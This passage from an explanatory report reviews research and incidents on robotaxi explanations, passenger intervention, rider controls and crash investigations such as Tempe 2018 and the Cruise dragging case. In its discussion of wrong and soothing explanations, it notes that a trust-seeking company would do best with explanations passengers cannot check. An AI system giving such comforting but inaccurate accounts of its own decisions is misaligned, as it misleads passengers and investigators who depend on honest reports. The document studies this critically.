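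On five-point scales, the neutral reason lowered perceived risk by 0.25 points compared with the plain status message, and the soothing version lowered it by 0.34. The difference between those two was too small to be statistically reliable. The soothing version improved people's mood by 0.18 points more than the neutral one. The researchers report that both versions raised trust, but neither changed people's intention to use a self-driving car or their satisfaction with the explanation.

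These effects are small. The published test statistics imply that the style of the message accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in trust and 3 per cent of the variation in mood and perceived risk. Most of the benefit for perceived risk came from giving a reason at all, rather than from soothing wording. The experiment did not include a car that had made a mistake, so it can't show whether kind wording would make passengers more forgiving of one.

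A candid explanation can therefore make passengers anxious even when the car is driving safely, and a soothing one can reassure them when it is driving unsafely. Comfort and calibrated trust are compatible when the car is working well and explains itself accurately. They conflict when something has gone wrong, which is when a passenger who has just felt an unexplained stop most needs an honest answer.

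Evidence that explanations can make people trust a system too much comes mainly from research on systems other than cars. *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020), an article in MIT Technology Review, describes a test in which 11 AI professionals at Microsoft used two popular tools that explain a model with charts. The tools sometimes helped them find gaps in the data. But the professionals often misread the charts and became more willing to deploy the model, even when the researchers had manipulated the charts to make no sense. A survey of about 200 other specialists found similar confusion and misplaced confidence.

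Only 11 people took part, and they were studying income data at a desk, not riding in a car, but they had far more training than a typical passenger. Omeiza and colleagues also cite research in which placebo explanations, which are phrased as reasons but have no real content, affected people about as favourably as real ones. In the CW-Net online study, an explanation changed people's beliefs even in a case where it did not give the true cause.

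That seems to contradict the finding that wrong explanations made people distrust a good driver. The results may differ because of what people could check. Anyone watching the video could see that the "cyclist" in the explanation was a pedestrian, but they couldn't check a chart of a model's inner workings against what they saw. If so, passengers will lose trust in a car over mistakes they can see through the window and accept its explanations of everything else, including how it reached its decision. A company that cared only about gaining trust would then do best with explanations that passengers couldn't check.

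A display meant to reassure passengers can also fail to do so. The same MIT Technology Review article describes a ride that Upol Ehsan, a researcher at Georgia Tech, took in an Uber test car. The car had what the article calls a "pacifier" screen, meant to calm anxious passengers by showing hazards in orange and red and safe areas in blue. Ehsan felt that the alien-looking picture mostly emphasised how strange the ride was.

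### Saying less, and choosing the moment

One response to these problems is to explain less often. In *To Explain or Not to Explain*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) collected explanations for 1,103 driving clips and ratings of how necessary each explanation was. According to *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024), they found that people preferred explanations in emergencies and near-crashes.

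In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) tested visual explanations with passengers riding in vehicles on real roads, using a mixed-reality display that added graphics to their view. They compared showing what the car had detected, what it was paying attention to, and both together, either constantly or only in risky traffic. Showing what the car had detected improved trust, perceived safety and awareness of the situation without adding mental effort, even though it gave no reason for the car's actions. They also found that explanations could be timed using an estimate of traffic risk, which was particularly useful when passengers had too much information.

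A picture of the car's surroundings may be enough to make passengers comfortable. It is a weaker basis for calibrated trust, because the planner may not receive everything the perception system detects, as in the CW-Net cyclist test.

Sometimes the best message may be none. Hamid, Li and Liang (2026), in *When2Talk*, gave 41 people simulated rides in virtual reality and compared two ways of deciding when the car should speak. One version announced every event at once. The selective version could also wait 20 seconds or stay silent, according to a plan that the researchers had fixed in advance. Participants rated each event from 1 to 7, and each pair below gives the rating for constant announcements first and the selective version second:

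| Event | What the passenger was doing | Selective version | Interruption | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 3.68, 1.49 | 4.71, 2.39 |
| Roadworks | Watching the road | Silent | 3.90, 1.63 | 3.85, 2.51 |
| Emergency vehicle | Using a phone, with pauses | Spoke at once | 1.90, 2.46 | 5.88, 5.93 |
| Later arrival time | Using a phone, with pauses | Waited | 4.02, 2.56 | 3.98, 4.22 |
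| Blocked drop-off point | Watching a video on a phone | Waited | 4.34, 2.51 | 5.10, 4.78 |
| Slight slowdown | Watching a video on a phone | Silent | 4.39, 2.20 | 3.56, 2.44 |

Waiting made the messages less intrusive without making them significantly less useful. Silence was also less intrusive, but when the car stopped for a pedestrian and gave no message, passengers could see the pedestrian but could not be sure that the car had detected one. One participant said silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event." Passengers' pupils also widened more when the car stayed silent, which may mean that they were more alert, although pupil size alone can't show whether they were worried.

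In the emergency vehicle case, both versions gave the same message at the same moment, yet their interruption scores differed by 0.56 points. Differences of about that size in other cases may therefore have little to do with the policy, but most of the gains from waiting or staying silent were three or four times as large.

Average trust was almost identical, at 4.95 for constant announcements and 4.96 for the selective version. But people who already trusted self-driving cars tended to trust the selective version more, while sceptics tended to trust the constant one more. Prior trust correlated strongly (0.72) with the difference in ratings.

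This split is a reason to tailor explanations to each passenger. A car could let nervous passengers choose more commentary and regular riders less, much as Waymo already lets riders choose how much the car announces. *Explainability in Automated Driving* proposes using language models to adapt explanations to the passenger's expertise and the urgency of the situation. In *TimelyTale*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues gathered several kinds of data on passengers to assess when they want an explanation.

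Changing the length and timing of a message doesn't make it less honest, but tailoring its content to a passenger's mood could, if nervous people hear only the comforting part of the truth. People may also want more information than is useful to them. In a simulator study of 39 drivers by Wang, in *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, people preferred more information even though it might slow their response to hazards.

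Research on public transport also supports short explanations. Bolzmacher, Panëels and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Security Perception in Shared Autonomous Shuttles*, surveyed 66 people online and tested a display and sound system with 12 in a real shuttle. Both groups preferred short messages suited to the situation, and judged brief messages combining sound and pictures best for upcoming manoeuvres, faults and emergencies. They welcomed information about the vehicle but not about other passengers, and rejected a display of where others would get on and off. Twelve riders are too few to measure an effect on trust, so the study is more useful as a guide to preferences.

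This evidence does not support silence after a stop with no visible cause, because the events that Hamid and colleagues left unexplained were either in plain view or minor. Comments from participants who wanted confirmation suggest that passengers would least welcome silence when the car strands them on a clear road.

### How far the results apply to robotaxi riders

In most of these experiments, the participants were in no danger because they sat in a simulator or watched videos at home. Their anxiety scores therefore probably apply less well to real rides than the findings on understanding do. People can learn from an explanation on a screen much as they would in a car, but a low anxiety score in a laboratory is weak evidence of how someone would feel alone in a robotaxi that has stopped in a lane of moving traffic.

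Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026), in *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction*, make a similar criticism of research on people's acceptance of self-driving cars. They argue that this research relies heavily on surveys, simulators and set-ups in which a hidden person plays the machine, and that it often studies drivers instead of passengers and includes too many technology enthusiasts. Their own field studies put 144 people in self-driving vehicles in real traffic and recorded their brain activity, heartbeat, breathing, faces and voices. Such measurements could reveal fear that a questionnaire after the ride would miss, but the studies did not test explanations.

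The participants were also unlike the general public. Their average age was 24 in the study of wrong explanations, 27 in the timing experiment and 26 in *When2Talk*, where nobody was over 30. Only two of the 39 people in the Oxford simulator had ridden in a self-driving car before. The studies included few older people, children or blind passengers, for whom a spoken reason may matter most.

Another limitation is that even the longest of these sessions lasted little more than an hour, while a commuter may take hundreds of robotaxi rides. Commentary that reassures someone on the first trip may be tiresome by the twentieth, and a passenger who has heard 200 correct explanations may stop checking them. In interviews for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), people who had used robotaxis said that their trust grew through repeated good rides and also depended on the weather, government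 oversight, news of accidents and their own knowledge of the technology. Because all of these also affect trust, an explanation may have much less effect on an experienced rider than on a first-time participant.

The explanations in these experiments were mostly scripted. Researchers chose which messages would be wrong and usually spread the errors across otherwise competent driving. A real car's explanations are more likely to fail when its perception fails, so a passenger might hear accurate reasons for months and then a false one when the car makes a serious perception error. The experiments can't show how people would respond to that pattern.

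Some of the findings probably carry over to real conditions, since different teams using different methods found that people value reasons, dislike errors they notice and want to hear more when the traffic is risky. The sizes of the effects are much less certain, and the review of 59 articles recommends tests in real conditions. The evidence is thinnest on calibrated trust. An experiment could test it by giving some passengers a car that drives well and others a car with a known fault. Half of each group would receive faithful explanations and the other half merely plausible ones, and the researchers would record which passengers asked to get out.

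## Whether a passenger can act on an explanation in time

A passenger who rightly distrusts a car still has to get it to stop. Atakishiyev and colleagues' safety argument depends on this step, because a message about an absurd speed limit prevents a crash only if somebody intervenes. That person has to hear or read the message, judge that something is wrong, decide to act, reach a control, and wait for the car to respond.

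### Five seconds at 35 mph

A car at 35 mph travels about 15.6 metres a second. The times below are generous assumptions, not measurements. They suppose that both people are awake and paying attention, the control is within reach, and the car brakes as soon as it gets the command.

| Step | Driver with a brake pedal (seconds) | Passenger with a stop button (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Hear or read the message | 1.5 | 1.5 |
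| Judge it wrong | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Decide to act | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reach the control | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Wait for the brakes to come on | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Total | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| Distance covered | 58 metres | 78 metres |

The braking itself is extra. At a firm 4 metres per second squared, the car needs another 31 metres to stop.

Suppose the message comes four seconds before the car would reach a hazard, which is then 63 metres away. The passenger's car reaches the hazard before its brakes come on, while the driver's brakes come on about 5 metres before the hazard, far too late to stop. With seven seconds' warning, the hazard is 110 metres away. The driver can now stop with moderate braking, and the passenger's car can just stop with firm braking. In this example, the three extra seconds of warning make more difference than having a brake pedal.

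The driver's total is in line with what Atakishiyev and colleagues report about takeovers, in which a car asks a human to drive. The driver has to receive the request, take the wheel and pedals, and carry out the right manoeuvre, which usually takes a few seconds in all. Responding to an explanation may well take longer, because the person also has to work out whether anything is wrong.

If the car fails to detect a hazard, it gives no warning, so the passenger would have to notice that a message was missing. The altered speed-limit sign is an unusually favourable case, because the car's message reveals the mistake and the danger grows gradually. If the car accelerates at 1.5 metres per second squared, it goes from 35 to about 52 mph in the five seconds the passenger needs. That would be frightening, but on an empty road there would still be time to slow down.

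### Three people who might step in

A driver supervising a driver-assistance car should already be watching the road, and can brake without asking anyone. Reading an explanation may take longer than reacting to the road. If the car surges forward near a school, the driver will probably brake first and read the screen afterwards.

A safety driver has the same pedals, but also has training and whole shifts to learn how a particular car behaves. Explanations can help such a driver before any emergency. The safety driver who became more cautious near a cyclist after seeing CW-Net's display had already done some of the judging and deciding by the time the car got close.

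In 2025, Tesla's robotaxis in Austin carried a safety monitor in the front passenger seat, who had no steering wheel but could stop the car. Futurism, a technology news site, described footage of one of these cars turning in to drop off its passenger while a large UPS truck reversed into the same spot. The monitor tapped "Stop In Lane" on the screen, and the car stopped in time. According to Not Tesla App's *How to Restart Your Tesla, Reboot or Reset Your Frozen Screen*, riders in those cars had buttons for Pull Over and Support, but only the monitor had Stop in Lane. The monitor didn't need an explanation, because the truck's reversing lights were on. A rider who saw the truck at the same moment could have pressed Pull Over, but the car was already pulling over.

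Robotaxi passengers may not be watching. Some fall asleep, and Tesla's Cybercab offers games and other entertainment. *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls* (Carlson and Lung, 2026) describes a Los Angeles man who woke when firefighters opened the door of his Waymo, nearly an hour after his six-minute trip had ended. A remote assistant had repeatedly tried to wake him through the car's speakers, then called 911. Austin's emergency services recorded 99 calls about sleeping riders in Waymo's first nine months there.

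This number is tiny compared with the number of trips Waymo provides. It counts only passengers whom the company's staff could not wake, so we can't infer much from it about how many are dozing lightly, drunk or absorbed in a film. But a message about the speed limit certainly won't wake someone who has slept through an hour of calls from a person.

### What the buttons do

None of the controls that passengers have in current services works like a brake pedal:

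| Service | Control | What happens | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Pull over, in the app or on the screen | The car looks for a safe place to stop | No time given |
| Zoox | Pull Over, on the screen | Support speaks to the rider to confirm, then the car pulls over | Not necessarily at once |
| Zoox | Emergency Call Button | Calls Support, who can ask the car to pull over or alert emergency services | The call may take a moment to connect |
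| Tesla Cybercab | Pull Over, on the screen or in the app | The car stops at the side of the road | As soon as safely possible, perhaps longer on a highway |
| Tesla Cybercab | Stop button on the ceiling | Requests the same roadside stop, ends the ride and calls Support | As above |
| Tesla Cybercab | Door lever, pulled up fully | Releases the door, and the car stops in its lane | As soon as safely possible, but at high speed the car may pull over instead |

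Zoox's confirmation call alone could prevent a quick intervention. If connecting and confirming took 15 seconds (again an assumption), a car at 35 mph would travel almost 300 metres between the start of the message and the moment it began looking for somewhere to stop.

Of these controls, only the door lever makes the car stop in its lane, and a light pull has no effect during a ride. Tesla says to use it only in imminent danger or if the car does not respond to a request to pull over, and warns that ending a trip improperly can cause an accident or death.

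Waymo's Jaguars still have a steering wheel and pedals, but Waymo forbids riders to touch them or sit in the driver's seat. InsideEVs' *‘Resisting The Urge’* reports that if somebody grabs the wheel anyway, the car should stop safely and alert Support, so the passenger would end the ride without gaining control of the steering.

A passenger who correctly judges that the car is wrong may still be able to do little about it. In ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), Elliot Slade describes a ride on Highway 101 near San Francisco in May. The car drove through the cones into a closed work area and sped up, with a highway patrol car behind it and an officer shouting "Stop Waymo." Slade knew the car was wrong because he had seen the signs, the lights and the cones. The Miami Herald's *Waymo Freeway Robotaxis Paused After Rider Says Trip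 Turned Terrifying* reports that he wrote at the time that he "felt utterly helpless", and that a remote operator reportedly intervened. An explanation might have told Slade why the car was there, but it would not have enabled him to brake.

Potter, in *Jeremy Clarkson Exposes Alarming Flaws During Tesla Cybercab Ride*, recounts what Clarkson wrote about two Cybercabs in Texas. One ran red lights, braked for obstacles that Clarkson said weren't there, and drove past the destination. It explained the last of these by saying that it was looking for a safe place to pull over, but then passed several places that seemed fine to him. Clarkson disagreed with the explanation but stayed in the moving car. The other Cybercab never left the pickup area, although its assistant said it was already moving. This time he could act because the car was stationary, and a Tesla representative told him to cancel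 and order another.

Giving passengers a real brake would solve part of this problem but also lead to needless stops. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 unexpected manoeuvres, of which 50 are mistakes. If explanations lead passengers to stop the car during 60 per cent of the mistakes and only 5 per cent of the correct manoeuvres, they will make 30 useful stops and about 48 needless ones. On a quiet street, a needless stop delays the trip by a few minutes. In a fast lane, it could cause a rear-end crash, and such crashes already make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The companies therefore have a sound reason to let the car choose where to stop, even though this means trusting the same software that the passenger has just found to be wrong.

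### Faults that leave time

The argument for explanations is much stronger when a car keeps misreading signs or braking for no reason, because the passenger then has several minutes to call Support and get out at the next safe place. Zoox's manual similarly tells riders to be observant throughout the trip and report any unexpected behaviour or close call immediately.

A report can also protect people in other cars. According to the recall report published by NHTSA, a Waymo car drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, and five more such events followed on 19 April. The company's safety committee began reviewing them the next day and restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Koopman points out in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick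 Fixes* that there was no apparent immediate action after the first event.

Eight days passed between the first event and the next five, which was ample time for a rider's report to reach an engineer. Even on 18 May, an early call might have kept some of the later cars away. Riders can phone or message Waymo's *Contact Support* service at any hour, although a reply to an email may take a day.

A stored explanation would make such a report more useful. NHTSA's document attributes the May events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. A rider can report only that the car went through the cones. The car's explanation, if faithful, could show an engineer which of these faults occurred on that trip.

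But reports help only if the company can repair the fault. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In November, three more cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and California banned the company's cars from its freeways from 11 November. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the state cited "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrections, so by then a lack of passenger reports was plainly not what prevented a repair.

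An explanation can also stop passengers from doing something harmful, even if they have no control over the car. When a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, Waymo cars sat in intersections while they called for assistance. InsideEVs reports that some riders got fed up and left without shutting the doors properly. They had walked out into an intersection without working lights, and their cars could no longer clear it because a Waymo won't move with a door ajar. Telling riders "The traffic lights are out, and the car is waiting for instructions" might have kept some of them in their seats.

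Whether a passenger should stay in the car or leave can depend on why it stopped. Zoox tells its riders to stay in their seats after an unexpected stop, while Tesla tells its riders to get out and move to a safe area after a collision, if they can do so safely. A passenger who feels a bump and a sudden halt needs to know whether there has been a collision. A false explanation could be dangerous, for example if a passenger stays in a car stopped on a railway crossing after being told that it is waiting for traffic ahead.

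Passengers may also need to be told what they can do. In InsideEVs' *‘Poor Dude’*, a rider in Los Angeles says a Waymo's doors opened only after she threatened to criticise the company on social media. Waymo replied that the riders could have left safely at any time. If Waymo is right, the car had not made this clear to them.

### Who is responsible for noticing

Relying on passengers could shift responsibility onto them. If a screen shows "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating" and the passenger does nothing, the company could argue after a crash that the passenger had received a warning. Companies' documents for riders already move slightly in this direction. Zoox calls it "critical" that riders take responsibility for themselves and their guests, in a passage that also forbids them to test the vehicle.

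It would be unfair to hold passengers to that standard. A safety driver has agreed to watch the car, is trained and paid to do it, and has a brake. A passenger has bought a ride, often to avoid having to pay attention, and either isn't allowed to touch the driving controls or has none. In the Phoenix area, Waymo lets 14- to 17-year-olds ride without an adult. It would be unreasonable for a developer to rely on a sleeping passenger or a 14-year-old wearing headphones as a safeguard against a misread sign.

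The objection is a good reason to leave passengers out of the safety case. Developers should show that the car is acceptably safe even if nobody aboard reacts, and treat any mistake a passenger catches as a bonus. The objection is a weaker reason to keep passengers uninformed. Train passengers can often pull an emergency handle, but few people would blame them for a derailment if they didn't pull it.

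The wording of a message can make this division clear. Zoox's manual explains that the hazard lights may come on when the vehicle pulls over for an emergency vehicle, and adds: "No action is required by you." A robotaxi stopped at a dead traffic light could display a similar message with the reason for the stop, a note that passengers need do nothing, and a pointer to the Support button for anyone who thinks the reason is wrong.

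## What investigators need after a crash or a dangerous manoeuvre

An explanation on a car's screen helps nobody if the car is empty. In the Molly problem, a scenario created by the British company ADA Innovation Lab and the Technical University of Munich, an unoccupied self-driving car hits a young girl called Molly as she crosses a road alone. There are no eyewitnesses, and the question is what should happen next. *"The Molly Problem" at a glance*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, presents the scenario as an alternative to the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about whom a runaway vehicle should hit. Bryn Balcombe, who chaired an ITU group on AI and driving, told Swissinfo that it was a way to make people think about how much a driving system must record and explain.

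Atakishiyev and colleagues report that 296 people aged 18 to 73 answered a survey about Molly, and that 75 per cent of them favoured travelling in self-driving cars. Balcombe (2022) presented the results in a talk:

| What people expected of the driving software | Share |
|---|---|
| To be aware of the collision | 97% |
| To stop at the site | 94% |
| To warn other road users | 97% |
| To alert the emergency services | 94% |
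| To recall the speed at impact | 98% |
| To recall whether it detected Molly | 96% |
| To recall whether it detected her as a human | 91% |
| To recall when it identified the risk of a collision | 93% |
| To recall what it did to avoid her | 96% |
| To recall near misses in similar detail | 88% |

Another 73 per cent expected a ban on driving software that could not recall such things. That figure may be the most informative, because a ban has drawbacks, whereas respondents gave up nothing by holding the other expectations. The survey was open to anyone online, so it probably attracted people who already cared about the subject.

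ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021) describes a separate study of whether people would pay for cars that stop after a crash, record it and call the police. Participants were willing to pay, but this willingness was weaker than their stated preference for such cars, which suggests that the market alone might not provide them. Most participants also assumed that self-driving cars would do all three, although the cars could not fully do so and the law might not require it.

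Atakishiyev and colleagues divide the investigation into the time before, during and after the impact. Some of the questions have answers that a data recorder can store, while others need an account of the decision:

| Phase | A record can answer | An account of the decision must answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Was the car speeding? Did it detect Molly, and when? Did it brake? | Why did it not brake sooner? |
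| Impact | Did the software register a collision? Did the car stop? | Why did it treat the impact as it did? |
| After | Did the car move again? Did it alert anyone? | Why did it move, or fail to call for help? |

Filling in even the middle column takes more data than the event data recorder in an ordinary car provides. This recorder typically stores speed, braking and seat belt use for a few seconds before a crash, but not what a camera or lidar detected. It may not save even that data when the car hits a child, because engineers designed it mainly for crashes that endanger the people inside, and hitting a pedestrian barely slows a heavy car.

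### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car hit and killed her. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software, with a safety driver at the wheel. The NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, used Uber's data to reconstruct the last seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
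|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
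| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the end, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. That alone need not have been fatal, since a car should also brake for a bicycle crossing the road. The more serious fault was that whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore repeatedly treated Herzberg, who was walking steadily across the road, as a new object with no history of movement. Even when the classification stayed the same for a moment, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane.

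When the software finally predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, another rule delayed its response. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake needlessly, so it had programmed the car to suppress emergency braking for one second while the software checked the hazard or the safety driver took over. The car did not alert the driver when this delay began. If a crash was still unavoidable when the delay ended, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to make a crash less severe.

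The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact. The safety driver had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The car was 243 feet (74 metres) away 3.9 seconds before impact. It could have stopped in about 42 metres within Uber's own limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake, so a correct prediction at that moment would have saved her.

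The log records what the software registered and when, but not why the changing labels mattered. To understand that, the investigators needed to know the rule about tracking history in the software's design. Together, the log and the rule explain the late response better than any single sentence from the car could have. If somebody had asked the car 2.6 seconds before the impact why it was not braking, a faithful answer would have been that a stationary bicycle was outside its path. A tenth of a second later, the answer would have been that a bicycle was moving along the next lane.

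A model given only the video might have attributed the crash to the darkness or the absence of a crosswalk. Either explanation is plausible but would have left the rule in place. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep the tracking history and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when it could not avoid a collision.

An end-to-end model might have left no such list of classifications. Investigators would then need the original sensor data and an exact copy of the network to rerun the scene, changing one thing at a time. A company that updates its cars every few weeks would have to keep that copy deliberately.

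Some causes lay outside the car, so even a faithful explanation of its decisions would not have included them. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely checked whether the remaining one was paying attention, although it could have. The NTSB concluded that an inadequate safety culture had contributed to the circumstances of the crash.

### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

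Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the robotaxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked the woman and the Nissan. Its software then misclassified the frontal impact as a side collision. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the woman was no longer in the lidar's view and that the car reached 7.7 mph while dragging her. The software also failed to recognise that the car was already in the lane beside the kerb, because it had estimated the car's location incorrectly.

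If somebody had asked the car why it was moving, a faithful answer would have been, "Another vehicle hit the side of the car, so it is pulling over." This answer gives the car's actual reason for moving but misdescribes what happened. It also sounds responsible, since moving out of traffic after a minor side collision is sensible. A passenger or remote worker who heard it might have let the car continue.

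The same answer would have been very useful to an engineer the next morning, because it shows that the fault lay in classifying the collision, not in detecting pedestrians or in the general rule about pulling over. Cruise described much the same fault in its recall. NHTSA records that Cruise recalled 950 vehicles on 7 November 2023 because its collision detection software could make a car pull over when it should have stayed still. Cruise said this could happen after a collision with a pedestrian who was low on the ground in the car's path.

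Cruise had a detailed record of the crash within hours. The dispute was over what it told the authorities. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated this for Cruise and General Motors. Its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Staff intended to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", so they did not mention the dragging aloud. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly.

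NHTSA received a copy of the video within hours of its meeting, but the media saw only a version that stopped just before the robotaxi hit the woman. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders had been fixated on correcting reports that their car, not the Nissan, had caused the accident. Their account of the Nissan was true but omitted the most important fact about the robotaxi, that it had dragged the woman. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permit to operate without drivers and accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging.

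The law firm Quinn Emanuel collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Even so, a forensic review could not conclusively establish which video the DMV had seen. Fortune (2024) reported that investigators also could not determine exactly what Cruise's remote assistance team saw that evening. A robotaxi company's records therefore need to cover the remote staff as well as the car. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noted that the report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but contained nothing about those at General Motors, which was also the law firm's client.

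### Finding which factors produced one crash

Investigators in both cases worked out the causes by hand. In June 2026, researchers at King's College London and Rice University presented a method that does part of this work automatically. The method, described in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026), starts from one crash in a simulator and searches for the things on the road that were enough to produce it. In King's College London's *Driverless cars are on the rise* (2026), Elimelech argues that engineers can use failure statistics to estimate how likely another failure is, but not to explain why a car made a specific error.

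Actual causality is a theory about the causes of particular past events. It covers what happens when several things change together, so it can identify both causes in cases like the car that stops for a red light and a pedestrian. Changing one thing at a time would miss both.

Elimelech and colleagues apply the theory to obstacles on a track. Let F(S) be what the car does when only the obstacles in group S are present. S is a sufficient explanation if

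F(S) = F(all obstacles)

and no smaller group within S gives the same result. Two further conditions keep the explanation sensible. It may include only obstacles that the car's sensors observed, because a barrier beyond the crash cannot have influenced the steering. The crash must also be of the same type, which in these tests means a collision with the same obstacle.

In an invented example, a car passes a cone and then hits a barrel. A crate stands behind the barrel, within range of the sensors. There are eight possible groups, and the simulator tries each one:

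| Obstacles on the track | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Car finishes |
| Cone | Car finishes |
| Barrel | Car finishes |
| Crate | Car finishes |
| Cone and barrel | Car hits barrel |
| Cone and crate | Car hits crate |
| Barrel and crate | Car finishes |
| Cone, barrel and crate | Car hits barrel |

The cone and the barrel together explain the crash. The car could easily have avoided the barrel alone, but swerving around the cone left it badly placed to do so. An engineer who looked only at the point of impact would have blamed the barrel. The car also crashes in the run with the cone and the crate, but that run doesn't explain this crash.

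Testing every group soon becomes impractical, because each additional obstacle doubles the number of groups. Elimelech and colleagues therefore rank the obstacles first by their degree of responsibility:

responsibility = 1/k

Here k is the size of the smallest group that contains the obstacle, changes the outcome when removed, and has no unnecessary members. In the example, removing either the cone or the barrel alone changes the outcome, so each scores 1. The crate scores 0 because it is never a necessary part of such a group. In the case of the red light and the pedestrian, the car would drive on only if both were removed, so each would score 1/2.

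The guided search has three steps:

1. The program removes random groups of obstacles, reruns the simulation and estimates each obstacle's responsibility.
2. It starts with an empty track and adds the obstacles in order of responsibility until the original crash happens again.
3. It tests smaller groups among those obstacles and keeps the smallest one that still reproduces the crash.

The researchers tested it on 32 simulated crashes of a car that a neural network controlled. The table gives the median number of simulations for each search, using 200 random removals for the guided versions:

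| Obstacles | Every group | Guided search, all steps | Guided search without step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 237 | 205 |
| 9 | 192 | 342 | 206 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 335 | 207 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 399 | 207 |

With all three steps, the guided search found explanations as small as those from the exhaustive search, typically two or three obstacles. It was slower than the exhaustive search in simple scenes but about three times faster in the most complex ones. Without the third step, the median explanation in scenes with 15 obstacles contained 7.5 obstacles instead of 3. King's College London's announcement that the method needs "orders of magnitude" less effort is exaggerated, because the largest reduction was about tenfold and came with an explanation three times as long as necessary.

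In October, *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) improved the ranking by moving obstacles as well as removing them. It measures an obstacle's responsibility as 1/(1 + d), where d is the size of the smallest change involving that obstacle that would have avoided the crash. In one case, removing any one of five obstacles would have prevented the crash, so the older measure gave all five a score of 1. The new measure gave 0.90, 0.66 and 0.55 to the three obstacles that made up the explanation, and 0.38 and 0.36 to the other two. A score of 0.90 means that a shift of about 0.11 units would have avoided the crash, compared with about 1.8 units for a score of 0.36. In tests in two simulators with 10 to 14 obstacles, the new ranking consistently led to an explanation in fewer runs.

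Neither version is ready for a real crash investigation. These tests used stationary obstacles, but real traffic moves and reacts. Investigators would also need a simulator accurate enough to reproduce the crash, and someone would have to decide which crashes count as the same type.

The method also looks for causes only in the car's surroundings. If investigators applied it to the Tempe crash, they would rerun the scene without Herzberg and find that no crash occurred, which would teach them nothing new. To find the fault, they would have to treat parts of the software as factors too, for example by rerunning the scene with the tracking history kept. The theory allows this, but these programs do not do it.

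*Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (Howard, Hawes and Kunze, 2025) describes a program for finding causes in moving traffic. The program estimates from a single action what a driver cared about, such as speed or a safe distance. It then plans for that driver twice, once in the scene as recorded and once with another driver's action left out. If the two plans differ enough, it counts the other driver's action as a cause. This could help with crashes that involve human drivers, who leave no decision logs. But the main test, on 115 scenes from German motorways, compared the program's results with the researchers' assumption that two cars close together in one lane influenced each other, rather than with known causes.

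### California bars Waymo from its freeways

In November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, but it did not publish an explanation of why three of them had entered the construction closure on Highway 101. The order also covered driverless testing. It took effect on 11 November, and the DMV announced it six days later.

KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that a second incident contributed to the decision. On Interstate 280, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were conducting a traffic break, in which patrol cars weave across the lanes with their lights on to slow everyone behind them. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being confused by a first traffic break but slowing down and staying behind the police.

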